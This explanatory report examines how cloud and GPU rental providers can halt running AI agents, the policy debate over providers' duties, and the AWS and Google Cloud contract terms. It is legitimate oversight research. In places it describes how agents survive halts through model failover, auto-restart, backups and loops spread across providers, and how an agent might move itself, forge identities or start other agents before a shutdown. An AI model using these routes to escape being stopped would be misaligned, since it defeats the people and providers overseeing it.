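# Cloud and GPU rental providers as a place to halt running AI agents

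## What a provider can switch off when an agent runs on rented machines

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop to use tools and take many steps toward a goal. The model outputs an instruction, such as to run a command or fetch a web page. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then outputs its next instruction. This can go on for hours with nobody watching, so an agent needs a computer that stays on. Many people who run agents rent one from a large cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, or from a smaller firm that rents out GPUs, the chips that AI models run on.

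The owner of a rented machine can turn it off, so the owner is an obvious candidate to stop an agent that is breaking into other people's systems or defrauding them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies renting out computing power should help enforce AI rules, for example by disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. They rated cutting off an account as "highly feasible" because providers control their hardware both physically and through management software, and already cut customers off. Cutting off one particular model is harder, and they judged that a provider cannot currently do it without looking at the customer's code or data.

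A provider can switch off accounts and machines, and the effect on an agent depends on how much of the agent is on those machines or in those accounts.

### The parts of an agent and the parties behind it

An agent has five parts that matter when someone wants to stop it. The model is a very large file of numbers (its weights), together with the GPUs that do arithmetic on them. The agent loop is ordinary software that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and returns the results, and it can run on a very cheap computer. Stored memory records what the agent has done and what it still has to do. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent use the model, a mailbox, a code repository or a cloud account. The network address is where other computers on the internet reach the agent, and it is often all an outsider can report in a complaint.

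These parts can run on one machine or be split among several companies. OpenClaw, an agent program that people install on their own or rented computers, keeps most of them on one machine, though the model usually runs elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Linux server* describes a set-up in which the rented server runs the loop and holds the agent's state and working files, and the operator connects from a laptop or phone.

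Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead split agents into separate parts in Managed Agents, its service for hosting them. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, its engineers first put everything into one container, an isolated package of software on a shared machine, and the whole session was lost if the container failed. They then moved the loop out of the container and the log of events out of the loop. For many tools, they put the credentials in a vault that neither the loop nor the code-running container can read. They made these changes for reliability and to protect against stolen keys, but a side effect is that no single machine holds the agent any more.

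Different people and companies control these parts. The operator rents the machine and runs the agent on it, the developer made the model, and the provider owns the hardware. If an operator rents a small server from DigitalOcean and has it call Claude, DigitalOcean can stop the loop and Anthropic can cut off the model. One company can also supply both the server and the model. Vultr, another server firm, publishes instructions for running OpenClaw on its machines with a model that Vultr also serves. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on a suitable machine. The developer has no connection to the running copy and cannot cut it off.

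The operator also doesn't have to be the provider's customer. In July 2026 an agent that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, worked partly from machines belonging to Modal, which runs customers' code in short-lived containers. Modal said the agent had used an application that a customer had built to run code from anyone and had left open to the internet without a login. The customer's account was in good order, and the customer had no part in the break-in.

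### The kinds of rented computing

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing, storage and networking and runs software of its choice on them. IaaS includes virtual machines and GPU servers. The other services in the table are built on such infrastructure and leave the customer less to manage.

| What the customer rents | Who controls the machine | Who holds the customer relationship |
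|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine: a share of a physical server that behaves like a whole computer | The provider runs the physical host; the customer controls everything from the operating system upward | The provider, or a reseller |
| Bare-metal GPU server: a whole physical machine | The customer controls all the software; the provider keeps the power, the network and the building | The provider, or a reseller |
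| Machine on a GPU marketplace | The hardware's owner, who may be a small firm or a private person; the renter controls the software | The marketplace |
| Sandbox service: short-lived isolated containers for running code | The service, which starts and ends the containers; the customer supplies the code | The service, which may itself rent from a larger cloud |
| Managed agent runtime: a service that hosts the loop and its working environment | The service, which often handles scaling and credentials too | The service |
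| Hosted model service: answers from a model over the network | The service alone; the customer never handles the weights | The service |

The less of the system a customer controls, the more selectively the provider can act. A hosted model service can refuse a single request. A managed runtime can end one session and leave the customer's others running. The owner of a virtual machine's host can stop the whole machine, but cannot single out the agent from whatever else the customer runs there without looking inside. Heim and colleagues exclude hosted model services from their definition of a compute provider. That distinction is useful here because refusing a request and switching off a computer have very different effects on the same agent.

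The division of control between provider and customer can vary even within one product. AWS's agent runtime, AgentCore, normally gives each session a microVM, a very small virtual machine that AWS manages. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* describes a variant in which the agents run on AWS-managed machines inside the customer's own account, and AWS and the customer share responsibility for security. The choice of model is separate, and AWS says the runtime works with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as from Bedrock, Amazon's hosted model service.

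Resale divides the power to stop an agent among more parties. On a marketplace, the hardware's owner can shut off the machine but may know nothing about the renter. The marketplace, which does not have the machine, can close the renter's account. Resellers of the big clouds manage the customer relationship but have weaker control over the customer's machines. When a reseller suspends a customer's billing sub-account on Google Cloud, the customer can no longer create virtual machines but can still use and change existing ones, so an agent already running would keep running.

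### What each halting action stops and what it leaves

The simplest action is to stop one instance, meaning a single rented virtual machine. *How EC2 instance stop and start works* describes the sequence for EC2, AWS's virtual-machine service. AWS sends the machine the equivalent of a power-button press, and the operating system shuts down its services. If it hasn't finished within a few minutes, AWS forces the shutdown. The instance loses everything in working memory, the data on its temporary disks, and any public address AWS assigned automatically. It keeps its attached network disks, its private addresses, and any fixed public address the customer has reserved.

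While the machine is stopped, the agent can do nothing, but its files are intact, and a loop that saved its progress to disk can resume from there. AWS also offers hibernation, which first saves the contents of working memory to disk, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, so even a loop that saved nothing itself could continue. Customers who want a service to stay up put their machines in an Auto Scaling group, which treats a stopped machine as unhealthy and starts a replacement. Businesses use this to recover from ordinary breakdowns, but it would work equally well if a provider stopped the instance and left the account alone.

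Suspending the account reaches further, though how far varies. When Google Cloud suspends a project for breaking its terms, it shuts down the existing workloads and locks the users out. If it suspends a person who is the sole owner of a project, it suspends the project too. According to the only reply in a thread on the AWS re:Post forum, *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, the customer loses access and every request to AWS fails, but AWS does not immediately terminate running instances or delete data. If that held for abuse cases, a suspension could lock the operator out of a machine on which the agent was still working. The reply answers a question about charges, and AWS may well treat abuse more severely, but a suspension does not by itself establish that the machine is off.

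Heim and colleagues mention that a provider could stop short of suspension by turning off only the workload of concern or by reducing the computing power available to the customer. Reducing computing power would slow an agent whose model runs on the rented GPUs, but it would hardly affect an agent that spends most of its time waiting for answers from a model hosted elsewhere.

Revoking an agent's credentials leaves the machine running but removes the access those credentials gave the agent. Cloud systems issue temporary credentials that stay valid for a fixed time. On AWS this ranges from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can cut off access before the credentials expire by removing their permissions, because AWS checks permissions at every request. The agent's requests fail once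 the change has spread through the system, which can take a few minutes.

Some resources, however, carry their own access rules and need a separate denial, and nobody can change the permissions of an account's root user, the identity with full control over it. Cancelling only the open sessions is weaker still. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that this does not affect anyone who takes up the same role more than about 30 seconds later, so an agent that can still request new credentials would regain access almost at once. These instructions are for a customer cleaning up its own account, and a provider acting on its own authority can presumably take more drastic measures. Neither can cancel credentials that another company issued, such as a key for a hosted model or a token for a code repository, which stay valid until the issuer withdraws them.

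Blocking network traffic also leaves the machine on. Blocking outgoing traffic stops an agent from attacking anyone. It also stops the agent's loop from reaching a model hosted elsewhere, so most agents would stall at the next step. An open-weight model on the same machine could go on computing, but without affecting the outside world. Blocking only incoming traffic can make matters worse, because it could shut out the operator and leave the agent free to make outgoing connections. OpenClaw's server program, for example, by default accepts no connections from outside its own machine, and the operator reaches it through an encrypted tunnel that such a block could cut off. Isolating a machine from the network, unlike stopping it, preserves the contents of working memory for an investigator to read.

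Deleting storage is the only one of these actions that removes the agent's memory, and the only one that cannot be undone. It erases only the copies the provider holds. It also destroys evidence and, if the suspicion was mistaken, an innocent customer's data. AWS waits before deleting a closed account's data. The University of Iowa, which manages AWS accounts for its staff, tells them that closing an account disables access immediately but that AWS permanently deletes the contents only after 90 days. AWS also lets owners reopen a closed account within 90 days. Both examples concern accounts that their owners chose to close.

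### A small server that calls a model elsewhere

The most common way to host a personal agent is also the cheapest, a small rented virtual machine. OpenClaw publishes instructions for setting one up on DigitalOcean in about 20 minutes, with one processor core, 1 gigabyte of RAM and a 25-gigabyte disk, for about $6 a month. The machine is far too small to run a capable model, and the instructions recommend calling Claude or GPT over the network instead. The agent's loop, memory and credentials are stored in folders on the disk.

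If DigitalOcean suspends the account and shuts the machine down, the agent's loop stops in the middle of whatever it was doing. The model keeps serving other customers, but it receives no more requests from this agent, so the agent takes no further action. If the operator had paired a laptop with the server so that the agent could run commands on it, those commands stop too. The machine itself has to be shut down, because the standard installation restarts the loop five seconds after it exits, and the loop's state survives a reboot. Ending the process from inside the machine therefore has no lasting effect. After a shutdown, the agent's files are still on DigitalOcean's disk, the model key is still valid, and the operator may have a backup made with OpenClaw, which works on any other host.

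If the model company cancels the key instead, the loop keeps running, and OpenClaw's *Model failover* describes what happens next. OpenClaw sets the failed key aside, for ten minutes at first, because some services return the same error during an outage. It then tries any other key or login it has for that company. If none works, it moves to the next model on the operator's list, and that model may well belong to a different company. Hermes Agent, a comparable program, can also switch to a backup model mid-session after a login failure, according to Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*. The operator must have configured the alternatives beforehand, and OpenClaw does not use them if a user has tied the session to one particular model. Where alternatives are available, the model company's refusal delays the agent by perhaps a few seconds.

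The $6 server adds almost nothing to the agent's abilities, but its owner can halt the agent outright, which the company supplying the model sometimes cannot do. However, the server is also the easiest part to replace. If one firm supplies both the server and the model, as in Vultr's instructions, a single suspension can cut off both the loop and the model. A backup model at another company would not help, because the loop would have no machine to run on.

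### An open-weight model on one eight-GPU server

An operator can download an open-weight model and run the whole agent on a single rented machine. Eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 640 gigabytes in total, enough for a model with several hundred billion parameters at one byte per parameter. The agent's loop runs on the same server and uses a negligible share of its capacity. No model company handles the agent's requests, so there is no API key to cancel.

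Stopping this machine clears the weights from GPU memory and ends the agent's loop, so no part of the agent is left running. Whether its files survive depends on where the operator stored them. On EC2, files on the instance's temporary disks are lost, while those on attached network disks remain. The operator can download the weights again because they are public. Losing the agent's notes, logs and collected credentials would be a bigger setback, so a careful operator keeps copies.

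A single suspension achieves the most in this arrangement, and it is also the only way to stop the model itself from outside. However, it stops only one copy and does not affect the same weights on another server. Since providers cannot identify a model without inspecting what the customer runs, a provider could not easily find other copies even in its own data centres. The provider should suspend the account as well as the machine, in case an Auto Scaling group or one of the operator's scripts is set to start a replacement. Starting a machine requires a request to the provider, which a suspended account should not be able to make.

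On a bare-metal server, the provider can cut the power or the network, with much the same result. On a marketplace, the hardware's owner can also do this, but the renter's account stays open until the marketplace closes it.

### An agent spread over many short-lived sandboxes

In larger agent systems, a coordinating agent hands out tasks to other agents or pieces of code, which carry them out in separate environments that last for minutes or hours. This design is mainstream. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS encourages set-ups in which a coordinating agent on microVMs sends long-running jobs to workers on larger machines.

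Stopping one of these environments does very little. In Anthropic's architecture, the loop treats a sandbox as one more tool. If the sandbox dies, the model receives an error message and can request a new one. If the loop itself crashes, a fresh copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. But if the loop runs inside the container with its files, "when the container dies, the run dies with it", as Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* puts it. Engineers moved the loop out of the container to protect customers from lost work, but as a result, switching off the container's machine no longer stops the agent.

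AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* states that an AgentCore session's microVM shuts down after 15 idle minutes or after eight hours, and that an explicit command can end it sooner. The session itself stays valid, however. The next call to it starts a new microVM, which can run for up to another eight hours, and any files or memories in separate storage remain available. Stopping a session is therefore closer to pausing it, unless someone also deletes the runtime, the stored definition of the agent from which AWS starts sessions.

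In the newer version of the service, which starts agents from a saved snapshot, deletion does not stop sessions already under way. According to AWS's *microVMs*, those sessions run until they finish, which can take eight hours. To halt such an agent promptly, somebody has to end the running sessions and prevent new ones.

Suspending the whole account should stop both the loop and the sandboxes, provided that everything is in that account and that the suspension shuts down what is already running. If one company hosts the loop and the log while two others host the sandboxes, a suspension by one sandbox company removes only some of the places where the agent can act. Tool calls to that company fail, but the loop can send the work to the other one. A suspension by the company that hosts the loop has more effect because it stops new tasks from being handed out, although code already running in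 the sandboxes may finish. The sandbox company can see harmful traffic leaving its own machines, but the loop it would need to stop belongs to another company's customer. In a case like Modal's, it would also have to cut off an account holder whose offence was leaving access open.

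## Three views of what providers should do about harmful agents

A provider can halt what runs on its machines, but people disagree about when it should. Some researchers want providers to check who their customers are and act against violations, as banks must. Trade associations for cloud and hosting companies, along with some rights and consumer groups, have objected to such duties. A third, more sceptical view is that providers' choices make little difference, because a halted agent can start again elsewhere.

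Most of the arguments below date from 2023 and 2024. They are usually about ordinary cybercrime or the training of very large models, and some apply to agents better than others.

### Providers should check customers and act against violations

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, argues that companies that supply computing power should act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies. At the time, governments were beginning to regulate the most powerful AI models but often had to rely on AI companies' own reports. Governments already use private firms as intermediaries. Airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding, banks keep records and block illicit payments, and cloud companies must report child sexual abuse material.

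They chose computing power as the place to intervene for several reasons. Chips are physical objects, so a regulator can find large collections of them, block access to them and measure how much work they do. Few companies own enough advanced chips to train the largest models, so the regulator would deal with few providers, each typically serving several AI firms. It could also identify the few customers who matter for this purpose by the size of their orders.

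The proposal gives providers the roles of securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, a provider guards its buildings, hardware and network to prevent theft of customers' models. Heim and colleagues judged existing protection good enough against most opportunistic thieves but not against well-funded experts such as state-backed hackers. This matters for agents because a developer can't control a stolen model, just as it can't control an open-weight one.

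As a record keeper, a provider logs who rented which machines and for how long. Providers already collect most of this for billing, so the role adds little work. After an incident, investigators could use the records to trace a network address to the person who paid for the machine.

As a verifier, a provider checks who its customers are and what they are doing. To estimate how much computing a customer has used, it multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the time the customer had them, and by the share of peak speed that such work usually reaches. The result is roughly the most that any single job can have used. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. One estimate is that a run of that size would occupy tens of thousands of the best chips then available for 90 days.

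A provider can also infer what kind of job is running without reading its contents. Large-scale training keeps thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with heavy traffic among them and little to the internet. In one set of experiments, software trained on such measurements told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues cautioned that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a real data centre. They added that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

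As an enforcer, a provider refuses, slows or withdraws service. The authors keep this role separate from verification. For instance, a provider may cut off a customer on information from the police without having detected anything itself. A provider can already enforce its own terms of service. The authors wrote that the US government would need new legal authority, formal rules on who may use computing at a given scale, and an official channel to providers to have them halt training or deployment on its behalf. They also suggested an appeals process.

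They set firm limits on what providers may look at, and called direct access to customers' code and data "not acceptable". They wanted providers to work from billing records and technical measurements, and to check closely only the few firms large enough to build or run the most advanced models. They would let providers report to the government only when there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For more detailed questions, they suggested confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip lets a customer prove one fact about a job and keep the rest hidden. Nobody had yet fully validated that technique for this purpose in commercial use.

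The scheme only partly fits harmful agents. The authors suggest that future rules could consider how much access a system has to the outside world and how little supervision it gets. But an agent on a $6 server is far below any threshold based on computing power. The provider has the operator's billing details and can close the account, but it wouldn't notice the agent from usage figures, so someone else would probably have to report it.

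The identity checks come from an earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, in which Egan and Heim (2023) asked the US government to make providers carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are. The checks would apply to customers buying about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, which Egan and Heim estimated cost $50 million to train. The provider would identify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, compare their details with government registries, and ask what the computing was for.

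Providers would also keep a running total for each customer and send warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The government could order a provider to pause or stop serving anyone who broke the rules. Egan and Heim thought this more precise than controlling chip exports, because a provider can shut off rented access at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

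They also saw a warning in banking. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. If providers behaved like those banks, a duty to act against harmful agents would achieve little until a regulator punished a provider for ignoring it.

The 2023 proposal covers the computing used to develop models but not the computing used to run them, which is what an agent needs. A footnote discusses an AI agent that seeks out more computers, perhaps to copy itself. The proposed safeguard is to verify that whoever rents computing is a legitimate legal entity. That might stop an agent from opening an account by itself, but only if the check covered small rentals, which the main proposal exempts. Elsewhere, the proposal mentions a tiered version, with light checks for all customers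 and thorough ones above the threshold. For most agents, the light checks would be the relevant ones.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) deals with agents directly. A company that serves an agent's model sees everything the model receives and produces, and can label the agent's actions so that others recognise them, monitor them as they happen, and keep logs. A user who downloads a model and runs it on rented machines bypasses the company and these safeguards. Chan and colleagues suggest that the provider of the machines could ask such a user to prove that equivalent safeguards are in place.

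They have in mind large deployments, which may involve vast numbers of agents and use enough computing to be noticeable. They offer this as an option to study and do not call for its immediate adoption, partly because a handful of providers dominates the market. Monitoring those providers' users, they write, would amount to monitoring much of society.

### Providers should stay out of their customers' affairs

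In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Many respondents argued against making providers supervise their customers.

One argument is that providers cannot see enough to supervise their customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain-name companies, told the department that providers have no means of monitoring what customers run on their servers. It said that even if they did, they would lack staff able to judge whether a piece of software was an AI model of the kind the government worried about, and would have to rely on what the customer told them. The coalition was objecting to a duty to report the training of large models,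 but its point applies at least as well to agents, because an agent's loop is ordinary software running on an ordinary machine.

Confidentiality was a common theme. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* said that large stores of customer data would attract government demands and hackers. ITIF, a technology think tank, shared the government's goal, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks. *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), from the consumer group Consumer Choice Center, warned of a threat to free speech and commerce.

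The Internet Infrastructure Coalition added that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign without checking all of them. It wrote that the government should not "require everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet."

Heim and colleagues try to meet the privacy objection by checking only a few very large companies. This does not work for agents, because anyone can run one on a small server. A scheme meant to catch harmful agents through identity checks would have to cover private individuals and small businesses, the people whose privacy the objectors were defending.

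The objectors also expected American providers to lose business. CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, listed global competitiveness among its concerns, along with privacy and whether the checks would work. If only one country's providers question their customers, some customers will rent elsewhere, possibly including honest ones who value privacy.

Small providers would find compliance hardest. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition contrasted the department's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per check with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The comparison is probably unfair, since a bank's review is likely to go much deeper than a check on someone renting a server. But Heim and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also acknowledge that new duties could keep small firms out of the market and concentrate power in the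 largest cloud providers.

Another reason for restraint is that customers depend on their providers. Chan and colleagues observe that renting computing is now the default way for a business to run its IT, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) commented on the rule on behalf of members in every industry that relies on the cloud. A provider that suspends a shop's account over one suspicious program may also take down the shop's website, payment system and records.

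Penalties could make mistaken suspensions more common. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected possible fines of up to $250,000 per violation to make providers too cautious in identity checks. A duty to halt agents could have a similar effect. If a provider faces a large fine for missing a harmful agent but loses only one customer when it suspends someone by mistake, it has good reason to suspend on weak evidence.

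In their strictest form, these arguments imply that a provider should leave its customers alone unless it receives a specific report of harm or a legal order. A court or someone who has seen the damage supplies the evidence, so the provider need not search anyone's files. Heim and colleagues describe providers as already following something close to this rule for customers' data, which they open only when they have permission, when they need to keep their systems running properly, or when the law compels them.

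They also describe a broader kind of neutrality that Microsoft proposed in 2017, under which large technology companies would refuse to side with any government in a cyberattack. By 2022 Microsoft was helping to defend Ukrainian government networks against Russia, so it did not keep to that position in a serious case.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to prevent, detect and deter malicious activity, and pointed to their long experience of finding fraud and abuse, so the industry's objections are not a demand for the strict rule. This position is compatible with the coalition's claim that providers cannot monitor workloads, because a provider can notice a stolen credit card or a flood of outgoing traffic without knowing what the customer's software does.

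Other responses also took positions between the two camps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on a consortium through which providers would deter abuse and might earn an exemption from the identity checks. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reported that Microsoft had asked the department to drop "burdensome and ineffective" data collection and keep what had the greatest potential. A year earlier, Microsoft had called for KYC checks on customers using advanced AI computing.

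The practical disagreement is therefore narrower than the word "neutrality" suggests. Hardly anyone in this debate wants a provider to ignore a well-documented attack from its own machines. People disagree about whether a provider should look for harm before anyone complains, and how much it should know about all its customers to do so.

### Providers are a weak place to stop an agent

On the sceptical view, an operator can replace a rented machine so easily that each suspension might only interrupt the agent, even if every provider acted promptly on every complaint. Much of the support for this view comes from researchers who want providers to have duties, because they discuss how people would evade the schemes they propose.

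Heim and colleagues expect that if one country acts alone, malicious actors and high-risk projects will move to places with less scrutiny. They also expect some customers to split their work among several providers so that no provider sees all of it. Chan and colleagues add that a malicious actor could assemble an agent from downloadable parts, and that users can run such agents on their own hardware without a cloud provider.

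Identity checks may not stop operators from moving to another provider either. Heim and colleagues mention websites that already claimed in 2024 to use AI to make convincing pictures of fake identity documents. Chan and colleagues worry that agents themselves might forge documents or steal real ones. They add that an agent can start other agents, and that there is no reliable way to tell when it has. A provider could shut down the agent named in a complaint and leave the agents it started running at another company.

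Heim and colleagues have a good answer to evasion for training, the case they care most about. Each new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the reporting threshold is slightly above the current generation, a developer must divide the work among more than ten providers, each with an enormous number of chips, to train the next one unnoticed. Few such providers exist, and coordinating training across them would be slow and expensive.

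That answer fails for agents, because an agent that fits on a $6 server or a single eight-GPU machine doesn't need to be split up, and any provider with a spare machine can host it. Restricting uncooperative countries' supply of advanced chips, as the paper proposes, could make GPU servers scarce there, but the small server that runs an agent's loop doesn't use those chips.

The strength of the argument depends on whether a human operator or the agent itself does the moving. A human operator needs only a backup, a second account and a means of payment. An agent that moves without human help has to find a machine, pay for it or break into it, copy its files and credentials, and start itself again. If it runs on a single machine, it has to do most of this before the shutdown, because it cannot act afterwards. Egan and Heim's KYC footnote addresses the self-moving agent, for which a legal-entity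 check would be a much bigger obstacle than for a human operator with a passport.

Someone who accepts the sceptical view would put more effort into other points of control. Chan and colleagues suggest the services that agents use. A bank, for example, could refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifier from a trusted company. They concede that an agent could avoid such a rule by using the bank's website as a person would. The company that serves the model is another possible point of control, unless the operator runs an open-weight model.

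A weak control can still be worth using. A suspension ends the attack in progress, and the operator has to spend time and money to start again. Quick suspensions could make a harmful agent unprofitable if moving it to another provider takes the operator a week, but they would do much less if a script can move it in a minute.

### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much privacy to give up for safety, but much of it depends on five questions of fact.

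The first question is whether providers have the legal power to suspend a customer, because a provider will hesitate to do so if it would breach its own contract. If existing contracts already let providers cut off a harmful agent on their own judgement, governments need not grant that power, and the debate is about whether to require providers to use it. If the contracts allow action only after a complaint or a court order, the strict neutral rule is already in force.

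The case for duties also depends on whether providers can detect harmful agents from external signs, such as billing records and network traffic, without reading customers' data. A method that finds most harmful agents but also leads providers to suspend many legitimate businesses would confirm the industry's warnings.

All sides care about the time to halt, which runs from a workload's first harmful act until it can no longer act. Waiting for a complaint is reasonable if complaints arrive and providers respond before much damage occurs. Agents can work without rest, so a response time that was tolerable for human intruders may be too slow for agents.

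People disagree about whether identity checks would stop the people and agents who cause harm or mainly burden everyone else. The answer depends on how many abusive operators rent under their own names. Checks would not stop those who use stolen accounts or work through an innocent customer's machine, because the real customer would already have passed.

The sceptics' case depends most on how often halted agents resume on another provider, how long this takes, and whether a person has to help.

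## What acceptable-use contracts allow providers to stop

A provider's right to switch off a customer's agent depends first on the contract between them. The AWS and Google Cloud contracts both let the provider suspend a customer on its own judgement, without waiting for a complaint or a court order, but neither requires it to do so.

Each contract consists of a main agreement covering payment, suspension and liability, an acceptable-use policy listing forbidden conduct, and further terms for particular products. Customers accept these terms by clicking a button. Large customers may have negotiated different terms. Google Cloud's standard terms, for example, do not apply to customers who have signed an offline version. Smaller GPU rental services and marketplaces write their own contracts, which may differ from either company's.

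### Conduct that the two policies forbid

AWS's one-page acceptable-use policy dates from July 2021, before today's kind of AI agents existed. AWS (2021) forbids customers to use its services to violate the security, integrity or availability of any network or computer. It also bans illegal or fraudulent activity and unsolicited mass email. The policy doesn't mention AI, but for most purposes this doesn't matter, because a break-in violates it whether a person or a program carries it out. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to the policy by October 2026.

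Google Cloud's policy bans unauthorised access only to Google's own services and the equipment behind them. An agent that breaks into another company's servers from a Google machine falls under broader bans on illegal activity, violating other people's legal rights, fraud (including phishing) and distributing viruses and worms. These bans also cover an ordinary hacker, but they may not cover an operator whose agent broke in without being told to, because some of them depend on the customer's purpose.

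Neither policy lists scanning, in which a program probes many computers for weaknesses, often to prepare for a break-in. Google's ban on testing for vulnerabilities again protects only Google's services. Security firms scan other people's machines for good reasons, so a general ban would affect them too. But AWS's main agreement allows it to suspend a customer whose use of the services "poses a security risk" to any third party (AWS, 2026), and a scan could meet that test before any break-in.

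| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct that would cover a harmful agent | Violating the security of any network or computer; illegal or fraudulent activity; spam | Illegal activity; violating others' legal rights; fraud and phishing; malware; spam; unauthorised access to Google's own services |
| Mention of AI agents in the acceptable-use policy | None | Yes, for agents made within Google's agentic services |
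| Responsibility for what others do | All activity under the account, authorised or not | Any use of the account, and end users' compliance |
| Grounds for suspension | A security risk, possible fraud or liability, material breach, non-payment or insolvency | A violation the project's owner has not fixed, repeated violations, missed payments or suspected fraud |
| Notice | At the time of suspension, with no waiting period | An email to the owner about the suspension |
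| Appeal | None in the suspension clause | Through a link in the email |
| Data afterwards | Kept for 30 days after an ordinary termination; no such promise after termination for cause | Marked for deletion after nine months of suspension |

### How AI agents entered Google's policy

Google has revised its acceptable-use policy several times since mid-2025. In the July 2025 version, Google Cloud (2025) listed eight forbidden kinds of use but did not mention the consequences of breaking the rules. In the longer October version, Google Cloud (2025) explicitly required customers to keep their end users within the rules, banned testing or reverse-engineering its services to find vulnerabilities or evade filters, and warned that violations could lead to suspension or termination.

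These changes probably had little to do with agents. According to Google Cloud's summary of its terms, the company brought its office software, Google Workspace, under the same contract on the same day. Much of the new text concerns Workspace accounts. In February 2026, Google Cloud extended the Workspace rules to Cloud Identity, a product for managing logins, and made no other changes (Google Cloud, 2026).

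Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy now explicitly covers customers' use of any "Agentic AI Services or AI Agents". The current version also adds rules for Google's mapping products and replaces "You agree not" with the firmer "You must not". According to ConductAtlas, Google extended the restrictions in its main terms to agents in October 2026. Among other things, customers may not use agents to avoid fees or to mine cryptocurrency without approval.

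As of July 2026, Google Cloud's terms for individual services defined AI agents narrowly, as goal-oriented systems that a customer creates, orchestrates or initiates within one of Google's agentic services, such as Gemini Enterprise. OpenClaw running on an ordinary Google virtual machine would not meet that definition, but all of the policy's general bans would still apply because the operator is using Google's machine.

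Naming agents therefore adds little to what Google may stop. It mainly clarifies who is responsible for agents built with Google's tools. The customer is "solely responsible" for such an agent's actions, must decide which data and systems it may reach, and must supervise it where it could do harm. Google had introduced terms for agentic services in April 2025, before the July 2026 text.

### Suspension and what follows it

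AWS's agreement sets a low threshold for suspending customers. AWS may suspend a customer if it "reasonably" determines that the customer's use could be fraudulent, harm other customers' systems, or expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It doesn't have to prove that any of this has happened. It may suspend all of the customer's services or only some, so it could stop one machine and leave the others running. It may act "immediately upon notice", so the customer has no grace period in which to object.

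Google describes a gentler process, in which Google Cloud expects a project's owner to fix a detected violation immediately and may suspend the project if the owner does not. Its guidance sets no fixed deadline for the fix. A warning suits a business whose server an intruder has taken over, because the business can repair the server without going offline. It is much less suitable when the customer is a deliberate attacker, who could use the time to copy the agent's files to another provider.

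Google also distinguishes between suspending a project and disabling a person's account. It can disable someone's entire Google account for serious violations, which cuts that person off from email and photos as well as Google Cloud. But if a project has another active owner, Google Cloud does not suspend the project's resources just because it has disabled one owner. An agent could therefore keep running after Google disabled the account of the project's creator, and Google would have to suspend the project to stop it.

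The two companies also differ in how they handle objections. Google emails the owner of a suspended project with instructions for an appeal. AWS's suspension clause has no appeal procedure, though another part of the agreement mentions reinstated accounts. Neither contract provides for independent review, so an innocent business must persuade the same company that suspended it.

Suspension alone does not require either company to delete the agent's files. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months and erases most of it about 30 days later, although some storage disappears much sooner. If AWS ends a contract in the ordinary way, it keeps the customer's data for 30 days and lets a customer who has paid retrieve it. It does not promise this when it ends a contract for cause, as it normally would with an attacker. An operator therefore cannot count on getting an agent's memory back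 from AWS.

### How far a provider may look before it acts

Before switching off a machine over a suspected agent, a provider may want to inspect it. Google Cloud's terms allow it to review a customer's applications, data and projects when it investigates a possible violation. That is more access than Heim and colleagues thought acceptable, since they wanted providers to enforce AI rules without looking at customers' code or data.

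AWS promises in its main agreement not to access customers' content except where necessary to maintain or provide the services, or to comply with the law or a binding order. Its acceptable-use policy lets it investigate suspected violations, but the agreement prevails if the two conflict. AWS could argue that stopping an attack is part of maintaining its services. On a stricter reading, its investigators could use only what is visible from outside the machine, such as network traffic, billing records and complaints.

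AWS can suspend a customer on that outside evidence alone, because its contract requires only a reasonable judgement that there is a risk. This makes it easier for AWS to halt an agent than to find out what the agent was doing.

### Whether the operator's intention matters

Suppose an operator tells an agent on a rented machine to break into a company's customer database. Both policies forbid this, and either provider could suspend the operator. AWS may also end the contract immediately if the problem cannot be fixed, or 30 days after the suspension if the customer could have fixed it but has not.

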